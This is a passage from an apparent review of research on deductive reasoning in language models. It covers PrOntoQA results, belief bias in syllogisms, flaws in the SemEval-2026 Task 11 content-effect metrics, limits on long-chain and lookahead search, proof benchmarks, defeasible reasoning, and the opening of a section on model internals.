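The model scored similarly on false and fictional ontologies, which is evidence that it followed the rules in the question. If it had relied on stored facts, it should have done much worse with rules such as "Every sheep is a feline", but it did only slightly worse. The margin of error was about five points, though, so a modest drop could have gone undetected.

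Saparov and He suggest that the model did better with true ontologies because it used its background knowledge to skip steps. A model that has learned that cats are mammals can go from "Fae is a cat" straight to "Fae is a mammal" without mentioning carnivores. A five-hop question then needs fewer written steps, which leaves fewer points where the model could take the wrong branch.

This would explain why there was no drop, but a skipped step can't be told apart from a remembered answer using valid proof accuracy. "Fae is a cat. Fae is not cold-blooded." would pass even if the model had recalled a fact about cats instead of using the rules.

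The prompts may also have helped. The generator takes each true ontology from a list of three. If it chose independently for each of the eight worked examples, 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%, of the prompts included an example built on the same ontology as the test question. The model could have copied part of its proof from that example without knowing anything about animals. With invented words, the generator drew a new ontology each time, so the model could not copy a chain from an example.

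### The same problems for people and models

Text-davinci-002 wrote out its steps, whereas Lampinen and colleagues tested models that had to answer immediately. Their 2022 study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, compared the probabilities that five models gave to the possible answers. The models were DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers also gave the problems to 625 people in the UK, who each answered one question per task, and later to another 360 people, who could earn a bonus on the hardest task.

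The easiest task was to complete a comparison. Given "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", the solver chose between "seas are bigger than puddles", which is true in reality, and "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows from the premise. People and models mostly answered correctly. Lampinen and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy, for people or any model, of whether the words fitted common belief, contradicted it or were nonsense. However, the models were generally less confident when the right answer contradicted belief.

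Syllogisms produced a clear effect. Here is a pair of arguments with the same form:

- All students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.
- All students read, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

Both are invalid, because the readers in the second premise need not be students. People often accept the first but are much less likely to accept the second. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

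Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in their participants and in all five models. The main error was calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of most people and models depended more on whether it followed from the premises. Even within a condition, models tended to get the same syllogisms wrong as people did.

With nonsense words, people and models on average leaned slightly towards "valid" but still showed some sensitivity to the logic. Individual models differed greatly. The PaLM 2 models distinguished valid from invalid nonsense arguments fairly well, while GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla strongly tended to call all of them valid. Those two models didn't judge the arguments by their form, even though nonsense words gave them no prior beliefs to rely on. Removing the meaning of the words can therefore reveal a default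 answer instead of an underlying ability to deduce.

The hardest task was the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, a solver must turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 could break it. Most people choose D, but many choose 3 instead of 7. People do better when the logic is the same but the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age of 21. The solver must then turn over the cards for the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

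Participants in the new study had to choose exactly two cards, so they had a one in six chance of guessing correctly. Overall, they did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people. Three of the five models did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and the other two showed weaker signs of the same effect.

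The nonsense version of this task is a poor control. Its rules have the form "if the cards have more bem, then they have less stope", and the cards list more or less of each, so a solver can compare them directly with the rule. An arbitrary rule about plural words also requires the solver to recognise that "shoes" is a plural. Some models did better on nonsense rules than on arbitrary ones, perhaps because the cards were easier to match to the rule.

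### Fourteen newer models and their blargs

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, repeated the syllogism test on 14 newer models. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made four versions of each, with real or nonsense words and with the premises in either order, 160 in total. In one syllogism, the premises are that all calculators are machines and all computers are calculators, and the conclusion is that some machines are not computers. The nonsense version replaces calculators, machines and computers with blargs, zimons and glorps. Both versions are invalid. Every model judged every version under four kinds of prompt and three randomness settings.

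Six models were right more than 95% of the time. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 99.6% and gave the same verdict on the real-word and nonsense versions of a syllogism 99.2% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.3%, and its two verdicts matched 75.6% of the time. When the premises were in the other order, the verdicts matched only 62.1% of the time.

Agreement between versions doesn't by itself show that a model follows rules. Llama 3.2 3B gave matching verdicts 92.1% of the time but was right on only 59.2% of the questions. It called about 9% of the arguments valid, and two unrelated sets of verdicts at that rate would agree about 84% of the time by chance.

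Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias by comparing accuracy on two groups of items. In congruent items, the argument is either valid with a believable conclusion or invalid with an unbelievable one. In incongruent items, validity and believability conflict. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher on congruent items, and 12 of the models scored higher on congruent items than on incongruent ones.

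This measure is flawed because it counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. The paper reports 76 valid items, 38 believable ones and 82 congruent ones, which are either valid and believable or invalid and unbelievable. If b items are valid and believable, then 46 + b of the 160 items are invalid and unbelievable. Together these make up the 82 congruent items, so 46 + 2b = 82 and b = 18. The other counts are 64 invalid and unbelievable items, 58 valid but unbelievable ones, and 20 invalid but believable ones.

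| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

A solver that answers "invalid" to every question would get 64 of the 82 congruent items right (78.0%) and 20 of the 78 incongruent ones (25.6%). It would appear to have a belief bias of 52.4 points, although the meaning of the words has no influence on its answers.

The same arithmetic applies to less extreme cases. Suppose a model is right on a share r of valid items and a share s of invalid ones, regardless of the words. Its expected gap is

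(18r + 64s)/82 − (58r + 20s)/78 ≈ 0.524 (s − r)

Any model that leans towards answering "invalid" will therefore seem to have a belief bias, and one that leans towards "valid" will seem to have the opposite bias. The last column of the table gives the gap that each model's lean would produce without any content effect, calculated from its published accuracy and its success on valid items.

| Model | Accuracy | Same verdict on real and nonsense words | Reported gap | Gap expected from the lean alone |
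|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.2% | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 92.1% | +7.9 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | 82.9% | +12.5 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 81.0% | +31.6 | +23.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 82.5% | −13.7 | −24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 75.6% | +12.9 | +13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 92.1% | +46.9 | +42.9 |

Averaged over all 14 models, the lean accounts for about 6.9 of the reported 10.8 points. The remaining 3.9 points may be a real content effect, since the remainder is positive for 12 models. The correction also changes which models look biased. Llama 3.2 3B has the largest reported gap, but nearly all of it comes from saying "invalid" too often. Gemma appears to have the reverse of a belief bias, but after correcting for its lean towards "valid", it has one of the largest remainders, at 11 points. These remainders are rough,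 because the four groups contain different syllogisms and some may be harder.

Leaving out the nonsense items would have avoided most of the problem. The 80 real-word items divide into groups of 18, 20, 20 and 22. On those items, a solver that always answers "invalid" would show a gap of only five points.

The best models' "valid" and "invalid" answers match the believability labels only about 52% of the time. Poddar and colleagues also conclude from this that the models struggle to judge plausibility, but the prompts asked about validity. A perfect judge of validity would match the labels only on the 82 congruent items, or 51.3% of the total, so a rate near 52% would be expected from models that do the task well.

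### SemEval-2026 Task 11

In early 2026, SemEval, a long-running series of language-processing competitions, included one on building systems whose logical judgements don't depend on content. Teams had to say whether syllogisms in ordinary words were valid. In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Other parts of the competition added irrelevant premises, 11 more languages, or both.

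The organisers divided the items into four groups by validity and plausibility. If A is the percentage of a group that a system gets right, with v for valid, n for invalid, p for plausible and i for implausible, the content effect is

CE = ¼ ( |A_vp − A_vi| + |A_np − A_ni| + |A_vp − A_np| + |A_vi − A_ni| )

The first two terms compare plausible with implausible arguments of the same validity, which is the usual meaning of "content effect". The other two compare valid with invalid arguments of the same plausibility, so they measure bias towards one verdict. A system that always answers "invalid" scores zero on the first two terms and 100 on the others, which gives a content effect of 50.

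Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, came close to this case in practice. They had language models convert each argument into formal notation, then checked it with Z3, a logic solver that has no access to the meaning of the words. Used alone, this method had a content effect of 26.28. The conversion often introduced errors, which nearly always make a valid argument invalid but usually leave an invalid argument invalid. The table compares the method's accuracy in each group with that of a majority vote among five combinations of model and prompt.

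| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 50.5% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| Vote of five | 95.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% | 91.9% |

Plausibility changed the vote's accuracy by 0.1 points on valid arguments and 1.7 on invalid ones. Both differences are within the margin of error for groups of about 240. But Akinfaderin and Diallo chose the five combinations partly for their low content effects, so other combinations might show larger ones.

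A system's rank depended on a combined score, its accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE). With accuracy and content effect both perfect, this is 100. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, showed that the score is extremely sensitive to single errors. The English test had only 191 items, so even a system with no content effect will make slightly more errors in some groups than in others. If it has accuracy a (as a fraction) and each group has N items, its expected measured effect is about

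200 √( a(1 − a) / (πN) )

This gives 2.3 for an accuracy of 98%, which is enough to cut the combined score by more than half. On the leaderboard that Muhamad and colleagues reproduce, two teams got one item wrong and scored 57.68. Another team got four wrong but scored 95.81 because its errors were spread evenly across the four groups.

Kartáč and colleagues compared the English submissions with simulated systems that had no content effect. Only four submissions had a measured effect significantly larger than chance would produce. The next table shows their formula applied to three models that judged validity without a solver.

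| Model | Accuracy | Measured content effect | Expected without any real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.17% | 14.67 | about 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 96.34% | 2.15 | about 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.43% | 2.13 | about 2.0 |

Kartáč and colleagues tested Qwen3 on 500 training items. The effect of meaning on its answers is clearly more than noise, though some of it could come from a tendency to favour one verdict. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on arguments that used abstract placeholders instead of real things. Muhamad and colleagues tested Gemini and take its score as a sign of bias, though an unbiased model with the same accuracy would be expected to get nearly the same score.

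One of the errors they attribute to plausibility is also disputable. The argument is that no bikes are cars and all bikes are vehicles, so some vehicles are bikes. Gemini called this valid and the organisers called it invalid. The competition follows Aristotle's logic, in which "all bikes are vehicles" implies that bikes exist, so the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. Kartáč and colleagues make this point about an argument of the same form, which they say breaks the structural rules for syllogisms but is still logically valid. They judged only four of their own system's 10 test errors to be clear mistakes.

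At least nine teams got a perfect score on the English test, but at least two of those scores depended little on a language model's ability to deduce. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini rewrite each argument with letters, as in "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." A short program then judged whether the argument was valid by looking up its form in a table of the 24 valid ones. Gemini's step was still a real test of language, because it had to recognise that "under no circumstances is a flower a tree" means "no flowers are trees". Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also used a table of 24 forms.

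In a preliminary test, Muhamad and colleagues also used the letters without the table. Accuracy rose from 92.10% with the original wording to 98.95% with letters, and the content effect fell from 10.63 to 2.13. The rewriting removed complicated phrasing as well as familiar words, so either change could have helped. Gemini scored 98.43% on ordinary wording in the main experiment, so differences in setup could matter as much as the rewriting.

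### Do content effects count against deduction?

Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026), in *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, present syllogisms as a way to find out whether models make genuine inferences or rely on shortcuts based on meaning. On this view, a content effect is evidence of a shortcut. That is correct if the claim being tested is that a model judges by form alone, because any real content effect refutes that claim. The models in Lampinen and colleagues' study showed such effects.

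Most of those models were still more likely to accept a valid argument than an invalid one when the conclusions were equally believable, so logical form also influenced their verdicts. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2026) looks inside the models for the reason both validity and believability affect their answers. Lampinen and colleagues propose that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree, in models and in people.

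People make errors too, so it is hard to treat a content effect as proof that no deduction takes place, as with Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenarios. Some researchers respond that human reasoning is also largely pattern matching. Others can point out that people do better when given time or training, although Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than half of mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the arbitrary card task.

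Still, making the same errors as people is not evidence that the models reason as people do. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied these errors from text that people wrote, or that models and people may both have learned to favour believable conclusions because most of what they encounter is believable. If the models copied the errors, the resemblance is weak evidence of how they reach correct answers.

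The strongest recent models no longer have to be defended by comparing them with people. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost perfect on both real and nonsense words, so belief can't have had much influence on its answers to those syllogisms. It could still have memorised the valid forms, because a syllogism has only two premises and a conclusion, and only 24 of the 256 possible forms are valid. A model that had learned those 24 would show no content effects, and neither does the table in the winning SemEval systems, but the model could not apply such a table directly to a proof that needs five or fifty steps.

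## Longer proofs, other rules and newer models

Researchers have made deduction questions harder than a short chain of modus ponens by adding hops and dead-end branches, bringing in other rules of logic, and allowing rules to have exceptions. The best models now answer nearly all standard PrOntoQA questions correctly, so these harder questions are more useful for finding where current models fail.

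### PrOntoQA scores from 2022 to 2026

*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 PrOntoQA questions, once asking for only the answer and once for written steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 97.0% right without steps and 98.5% with them. The table lists these scores with earlier ones, including two for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 from *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025).

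| Year of test or paper | Model | Questions | Steps written? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | text-davinci-002 | Fictional, 5 hops, top-down | Yes | 54.5% of proofs |
| 2023 | LLaMA-33B | True, 3 to 5 hops | Yes | 87.8% of labels, 64.8% of proofs |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | False with distractors, 1 to 3 hops | Almost never | 83% of labels |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | False with distractors, 1 to 3 hops | Yes | 98% of labels |
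| 2026 | GPT-4o | Version not specified | No / yes | 83.5% / 94.5% of labels |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Version not specified | No / yes | 97.0% / 98.5% of labels |

The rise is real but hard to measure, because the rows differ in proof length, kind of ontology and definition of success. Wang and colleagues describe the dataset without giving the number of hops or the kind of ontology.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs with Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish two kinds of benchmark saturation. In ceiling saturation, the best two or three models score about 95% or more. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90%, and the test no longer separates strong models from middling ones. When models write out their steps, PrOntoQA has reached ceiling saturation and is close to discriminative saturation. In Wang and colleagues' test,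 GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4 scored 94.5%, 96.0% and 98.5%, a spread of eight questions out of 200. Only the small Qwen2.5 7B was clearly behind, at 86.1%. On ProofWriter, which has the extra label "Unknown", the three larger models ranged from 72.5% to 87.1%.

PrOntoQA still separates models that answer without steps. Qwen2.5 scored 67.5% that way, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were more than ten points behind GPT-5.4.

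### Did progress stall in 2024?

McGinness and Baumgartner compared the leading models of December 2023 with those of August 2024 and concluded that progress in reasoning had stalled. They used "steamroller problems", which are PrOntoQA questions with false ontologies and distractors. Those conditions are difficult, but the proofs took only one to three hops, fewer than the five Saparov and He used in 2022.

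Each model answered 100 questions at each length under each of six prompts. One prompt contained only the question, one added an instruction to reason step by step, and one added a worked example. The other three presented strategies from automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs. "Bottom up" is forward chaining. "Top down" starts from the query and looks for rules that could prove it. The "magic set" method works backwards to find the relevant rules, then forwards using only those.

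| Prompt | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83% | 93% | 83% | 73% |
| Step by step | 75% | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| Step by step with example | 94% | 93% | 85% | 92% |
| Bottom up | 95% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Top down | 99% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Magic set | 94% | 90% | 94% | 91% |

GPT-4o beat GPT-4 by ten points when the prompt only asked the question. But GPT-4's answers to that prompt averaged 1.8 tokens, usually just "True" or "False", while GPT-4o's averaged 300. McGinness and Baumgartner therefore attribute nearly all the improvement to models writing out steps without being asked, because of either their training or a hidden prompt.

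The test had little room to show improvement. GPT-4 already scored between 94% and 99% with four of the six prompts, so even a much better model could have scored only slightly higher. The stalled scores therefore don't show that the models stopped improving. Each score is based on about 300 questions, which gives a margin of error of two or three points near the top, and renaming the concepts later raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by nearly ten points. Small gaps between leading models on these questions therefore don't mean much.

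They also report only a weak correlation between writing every required step and getting the right answer. A weak correlation is almost unavoidable when a model gets nearly every answer right. If 95% of its answers are right and 60% of its responses contain a complete proof, the correlation is only 0.28 even when every complete proof comes with a right answer.

Harder tests show clear progress after August 2024. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's V3 with its R1. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The test was the hard part of NLGraph, in which models find paths through networks, a task equivalent to finding simple proofs. V3 found 79% of the paths and R1 found 96%. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 75% and its reasoning model o3-mini found 99%. V3 was already writing steps,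 so the gain came from how R1 had learned to use them. This is good evidence against McGinness and Baumgartner's suggestion that further training might not improve reasoning.

### How errors add up over more hops

Occasional slips add up over a long proof, so a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that a model lacks the rule. If a model gets each hop right 99% of the time and its slips are independent, it completes 95% of five-hop proofs and 61% of fifty-hop ones. If it guesses the label after any slip, its label accuracy over n hops is ½(1 + 0.99ⁿ), or about 80% at fifty hops.

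Independent errors are recognisable because doubling a proof's length squares the proof accuracy. Repeated attempts at the same question also go wrong in different places, and a majority vote among enough of them usually gives the right label.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) reports a fall that does not fit this pattern. It tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with their reasoning mode switched off. The prompt contained a chain of facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains. All three models scored at least 94% on up to three hops. If six hops were as reliable as two runs of three, they would have scored at least 88% on six, but Kimi scored 29% and the other two fell to chance. The models had to answer without writing steps, so the most likely cause is a limit on how many hops they can chain in one pass through the network. A model with that limit could still apply the rule correctly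 when it writes out the steps.

Writing out the steps removes that limit, but models still fail on very long chains. Rameshkumar and colleagues gave models lists of numbered links that formed a single unbranched chain of up to 1,536 steps and asked for the path from one end to the other, which required no search. Every model's accuracy dropped sharply on long chains, and the researchers concluded that the models fail to truly generalise.

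But when the links appeared in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect, even though the path was just as long. A model could copy the list and no longer had to find the next link in a shuffled one. So shuffled chains seem to be hard largely because the model has to find the right link.

Accuracy can collapse suddenly as chains get longer, even if the model follows the same procedure throughout. A longer chain has more steps and also gives the model more links to look through at each one, so its error rate per step may rise with length. Suppose the chance of an error at each step is 0.02% times the number of steps in the chain. The model then completes 98% of ten-step chains, 61% of fifty-step chains, 13% of hundred-step chains and almost no 200-step chains. To separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more links to search, a tester could keep the proof at five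 steps and add more and more irrelevant rules.

Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning on branching networks that required looking at least 300 steps ahead. In 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that there was no path, it had overlooked a necessary link partway along in 15 and one of the starting branches in five. Its later steps were consistent with what it had already written. A person who understood the task could make the same mistake when searching a long list. In another 20 cases R1 gave a wrong path, and in 16 of those it had invented a link. Inventing a link is harder to excuse because nothing in the question supported it, and it resembles text-davinci-002's invention of "Numpuses are jompuses".

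Other patterns would be more direct evidence against a model having the rule. The model might repeatedly make the same invalid inference, such as applying rules backwards, from impus to wumpus. Its errors might cluster around one wording even when the number of hops and the amount of text stay the same. Or, over many attempts, it might give the same wrong answer in a clear majority of them.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind, found both slips and shortcuts in the models' work. They wrote programs that generate tasks that are tedious for a person but not difficult. In one, the model sees a formula built from operations such as "and", "or" and "not", and picks which of four assignments of true and false makes the formula true. With 16 basic statements, OpenAI's o1 scored 100% on formulas of depth 4, 73%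 at depth 8 and 35% at depth 12, where guessing gives 25%. Because formulas branch, the work can grow much faster than the depth. A formula of depth 4 has at most about 15 two-part operations, but one of depth 12 can have about 4,000, enough that even a very reliable solver would make mistakes.

Malek and colleagues also saw models look for quick ways to rule out options instead of evaluating the formula, which worked only on small formulas. Here the fall in accuracy does come from a shortcut, and the evidence for this is the models' written reasoning rather than their scores.

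A second task, choosing the negation of a formula, varied the names in the formula. Malek and colleagues say that every model did best with single letters and worst with random 20-character strings, but their published scores are less uniform. At depth 12, o1 scored 75% with letters and 62% with random strings, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both. With letters, R1 scored 15% at depth 4 and 82% at depth 12. Difficulty with logic can't easily explain why R1 did so much worse on the shorter formulas, so at least some of its errors probably had another cause, such as the format of its answers.

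### More branches that lead nowhere

A long chain with one possible move at each step doesn't require planning. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore built DeepRD, a dataset that lets the tester set the number of branches separately from how far ahead a solver must look to choose between them. In one question, Fae is inesam, and the solver must give the next step in a proof that Fae is detmi. Everyone who is inesam is both appddi and imuack. Anyone appddi is moeodf, and anyone imuack is detmi. The right next step is "Fae is imuack", but a solver has to look one step past it to know that.

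They measure this distance by lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to rule out all but one first step. The question about Fae has a lookahead of 2. A chain of any length has a lookahead of 1 because it has only one possible first step.

DeepRD has lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start, with ten questions for each combination. The models only had to name the next step. Accuracy began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64 for R1 and OpenAI's o3 models, and at shorter lookaheads for V3 and GPT-4o. It settled near one half with two branches and near one quarter with four, which is what guessing would give. Ten questions per combination are too few to show exactly where accuracy collapses, but the pattern held over many lookaheads.

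The reasoning models rarely ran out of space to write. On the version of the task with numbered links, the models tended to write less as the lookahead grew. A solver that searched but occasionally made mistakes should write more on harder questions. The shorter output suggests that the models often stopped searching, which accumulated errors can't explain. They may still have been searching on the easier questions.

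### Training a model to look further ahead

Part of the weakness may come from the training data. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* notes that randomly generated networks usually have a lookahead of only 1 or 2, so a model trained on them seldom needs to search. The study introduced a balanced set with lookaheads spread evenly over a range, but its small transformers still did worse as the networks grew.

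*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, from the same research group, got much further by raising the difficulty of the training questions in stages. The models had to name the next step of a proof without writing any reasoning first. Once a model reached 98% accuracy on its recent training questions, it moved to a greater lookahead and a larger set of invented words. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, reached 98% on questions with lookaheads of up to 256. When trained with the same amount of computation but no stages, it stayed at about 45%, which is roughly what guessing would give, since the hardest questions had two chains to choose between.

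Those questions were long but had only two chains. When the researchers allowed three chains, the lookahead that Qwen3 reached within a fixed budget fell from 128 to 72, and with four it fell to 64.

They also fitted a curve to the lookahead L that a model reached after an amount of training computation C:

L = L_max (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)ᵏ))

Here L_max is a ceiling, and C₀ and k set how quickly the model approaches it. For Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, the fitted ceilings were 51, 82 and 235. Size therefore helped, contrary to the earlier study. But Qwen3-0.6B had a higher ceiling, about 324, so size wasn't the only factor. The ceilings are extrapolations, and for the largest Pythia model, the curve did not predict later progress significantly better than one with no ceiling.

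Zhang and colleagues' construction for SimpleLogic needed a layer for every step, so with that method a few dozen layers would not be enough to look 256 steps ahead in one pass. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction that needs fewer layers, because each extra layer doubles the distance the network can check before every move. Eight doublings take it from 1 step to 256. The paper also proves that a two-layer version of depth-first search can emerge from training on written traces. Nobody has shown that Qwen3 uses the doubling method, but the result means that a small number of layers is no longer a reason to think deep lookahead must be a trick.

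The skill transferred only slightly to PrOntoQA. On a version extended to 64 hops, with thinking mode off, the larger Qwen3-1.7B scored 57.1% after staged training and 52.0% after training without stages. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Learning to find the next step in one family of invented-word questions evidently did not teach the model a general method for long proofs.

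### Proof by cases, contradiction and other rules

Saparov and colleagues extended PrOntoQA in 2023 to cover rules beyond modus ponens, in a dataset called PrOntoQA-OOD. Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, used it to test 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on six rules. One is modus ponens. The other five look like this:

| Rule | Example |
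|---|---|
| Conjunction introduction | Max is a wumpus. Max is a lempus. So Max is a wumpus and a lempus. |
| Conjunction elimination | Max is a wumpus and a lempus. So Max is a wumpus. |
| Disjunction introduction | Max is a wumpus. So Max is a wumpus or a lempus. |
| Proof by cases | Max is a wumpus or a lempus. Every wumpus is an impus, and so is every lempus. So Max is an impus. |
| Proof by contradiction | Suppose Max is a wumpus. Every wumpus is an impus, but Max is not an impus. So Max is not a wumpus. |

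Proof by cases and proof by contradiction are harder because the solver has to suppose something, work out what follows and then drop the supposition, which modus ponens never requires. Hsiao and Dutta report that success on proof by cases jumps between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and success on proof by contradiction between 1.5 and 1.6 billion. They interpret these jumps as thresholds in model size.

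The second threshold is doubtful. The model with about 1.5 billion parameters is the largest GPT-2, from 2019, and the ones with 1.6 billion are versions of Stable LM 2, trained on a much wider range of text. GPT-2 also got three worked examples instead of eight, because it can't process a longer prompt. Either difference is a more likely cause of the gap in performance than 0.1 billion extra parameters. Hsiao and Dutta's fine-tuning results also suggest that size isn't decisive. After training on 1,620 worked examples, six models with at most 355 million parameters improved greatly on modus ponens and the first three rules in the table, even without examples in the prompt.

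Arkoudas and Batzoglou's ProofGrid benchmark gives much stronger models a harder version of this test, with no familiar content. In most tasks, a model must write, check or repair a proof in a small formal language, and a program verifies every step. The model can't pass by guessing a label, as it can on PrOntoQA.

On a basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. The same models scored within four points of each other on MATH 500, a popular set of mathematics problems. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that on one medium-difficulty item from that harder set, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok-4 all found a shorter proof than Vampire, a leading automated theorem prover, did. GPT-5.1's proof was correct but much longer. As of April 2026, no model could solve the hardest ProofGrid tasks.

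These results extend the evidence for deduction well beyond modus ponens, because a proof whose steps have been checked can't reach its conclusion by a lucky guess. Oddly, though, models often wrote proofs containing an invalid step that they rejected when asked about that step alone. A model may have learned the rule but apply it less reliably in a long proof, or it may use one method to judge single steps and another to write proofs. Showing the model its own step again, with more and more of the surrounding proof restored, might help distinguish these explanations.

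### Rules with exceptions

In all the logic so far, a conclusion that follows from some statements still follows after more are added. With everyday rules, new information can undo a conclusion. If birds normally fly and Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies, and to withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Philosophers call this defeasible reasoning.

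*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests language models with invented words such as "Kitylu" and "Deraw". Each conversation gives some general rules and a hypothesis, then adds facts one at a time. After each fact, the model says whether the hypothesis holds. One part of the test uses default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. There, the model also says whether the new fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or made no difference. A program computes the correct answers.

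Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases where the model had just said "yes" and compared its accuracy after updates that support the hypothesis with its accuracy after updates that defeat it. They call the difference in accuracy confirmation bias. The second part of the test covers inheritance, where a member of a kind has that kind's properties unless something blocks them.

| Model | Gap on default rules | Gap on inheritance |
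|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 points | 25 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 points | 0 points |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 67 points | 30 points |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 1 point | 7 points |

In tests of default rules, GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer after only 3.5% of the defeating updates. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95.4% of them as weakening the hypothesis but revised its answer only 20.3% of the time.

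"Confirmation bias" may be the wrong name for this. A model that always repeated "yes" would score 100% after supporting updates and 0% after defeating ones, without favouring any kind of evidence. A model could also be reading "Kitylus are normally bright" as "every Kitylu is bright". That reading would be correct in PrOntoQA, where rules have no exceptions, but it makes a later exception contradict the rule instead of limiting it. Neither explanation fits every result. GPT-5-mini showed no gap on inheritance, so it can withdraw a conclusion when the question has a different structure.

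The order of the two questions also mattered. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the update first, Qwen3-32B's gap with thinking off rose from 67 to 82 points. A version of Google's Gemma 4 went from no gap to one of 26 points. The logic was identical in both orders, so something besides the rules affected these models' answers. In the original order, turning thinking on nearly closed Qwen3's gap, which suggests that much of the failure came from how the model used the rules when it answered immediately.

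## What has been found inside the models

Two models can answer the same logic questions correctly but compute the answers in different ways. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained small transformers to determine whether one implication follows from five others, such as whether A → E follows from K → F, C → D, B → C, A → B and D → E. A model that wrote out the chain before answering learned to link the rules. A second model, which gave only the answer, also did well, but it was counting letters. This worked because "no" questions in this early version of the dataset had one more distinct letter than "yes" questions. Maltoni and Ferrara could not tell this from the scores and discovered it by examining the model's internals and running extra tests.

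### Attention heads, probes and interventions

A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head gives every earlier token a weight, then adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token's vector.

The induction head is a common type of attention head. If a text contains "A B" and later reaches A again, the head finds the earlier A and makes B more likely to come next. A hop requires a similar lookup. After writing "Max is a tumpus", a model has to find "Tumpuses are wumpuses" and retrieve "wumpus".

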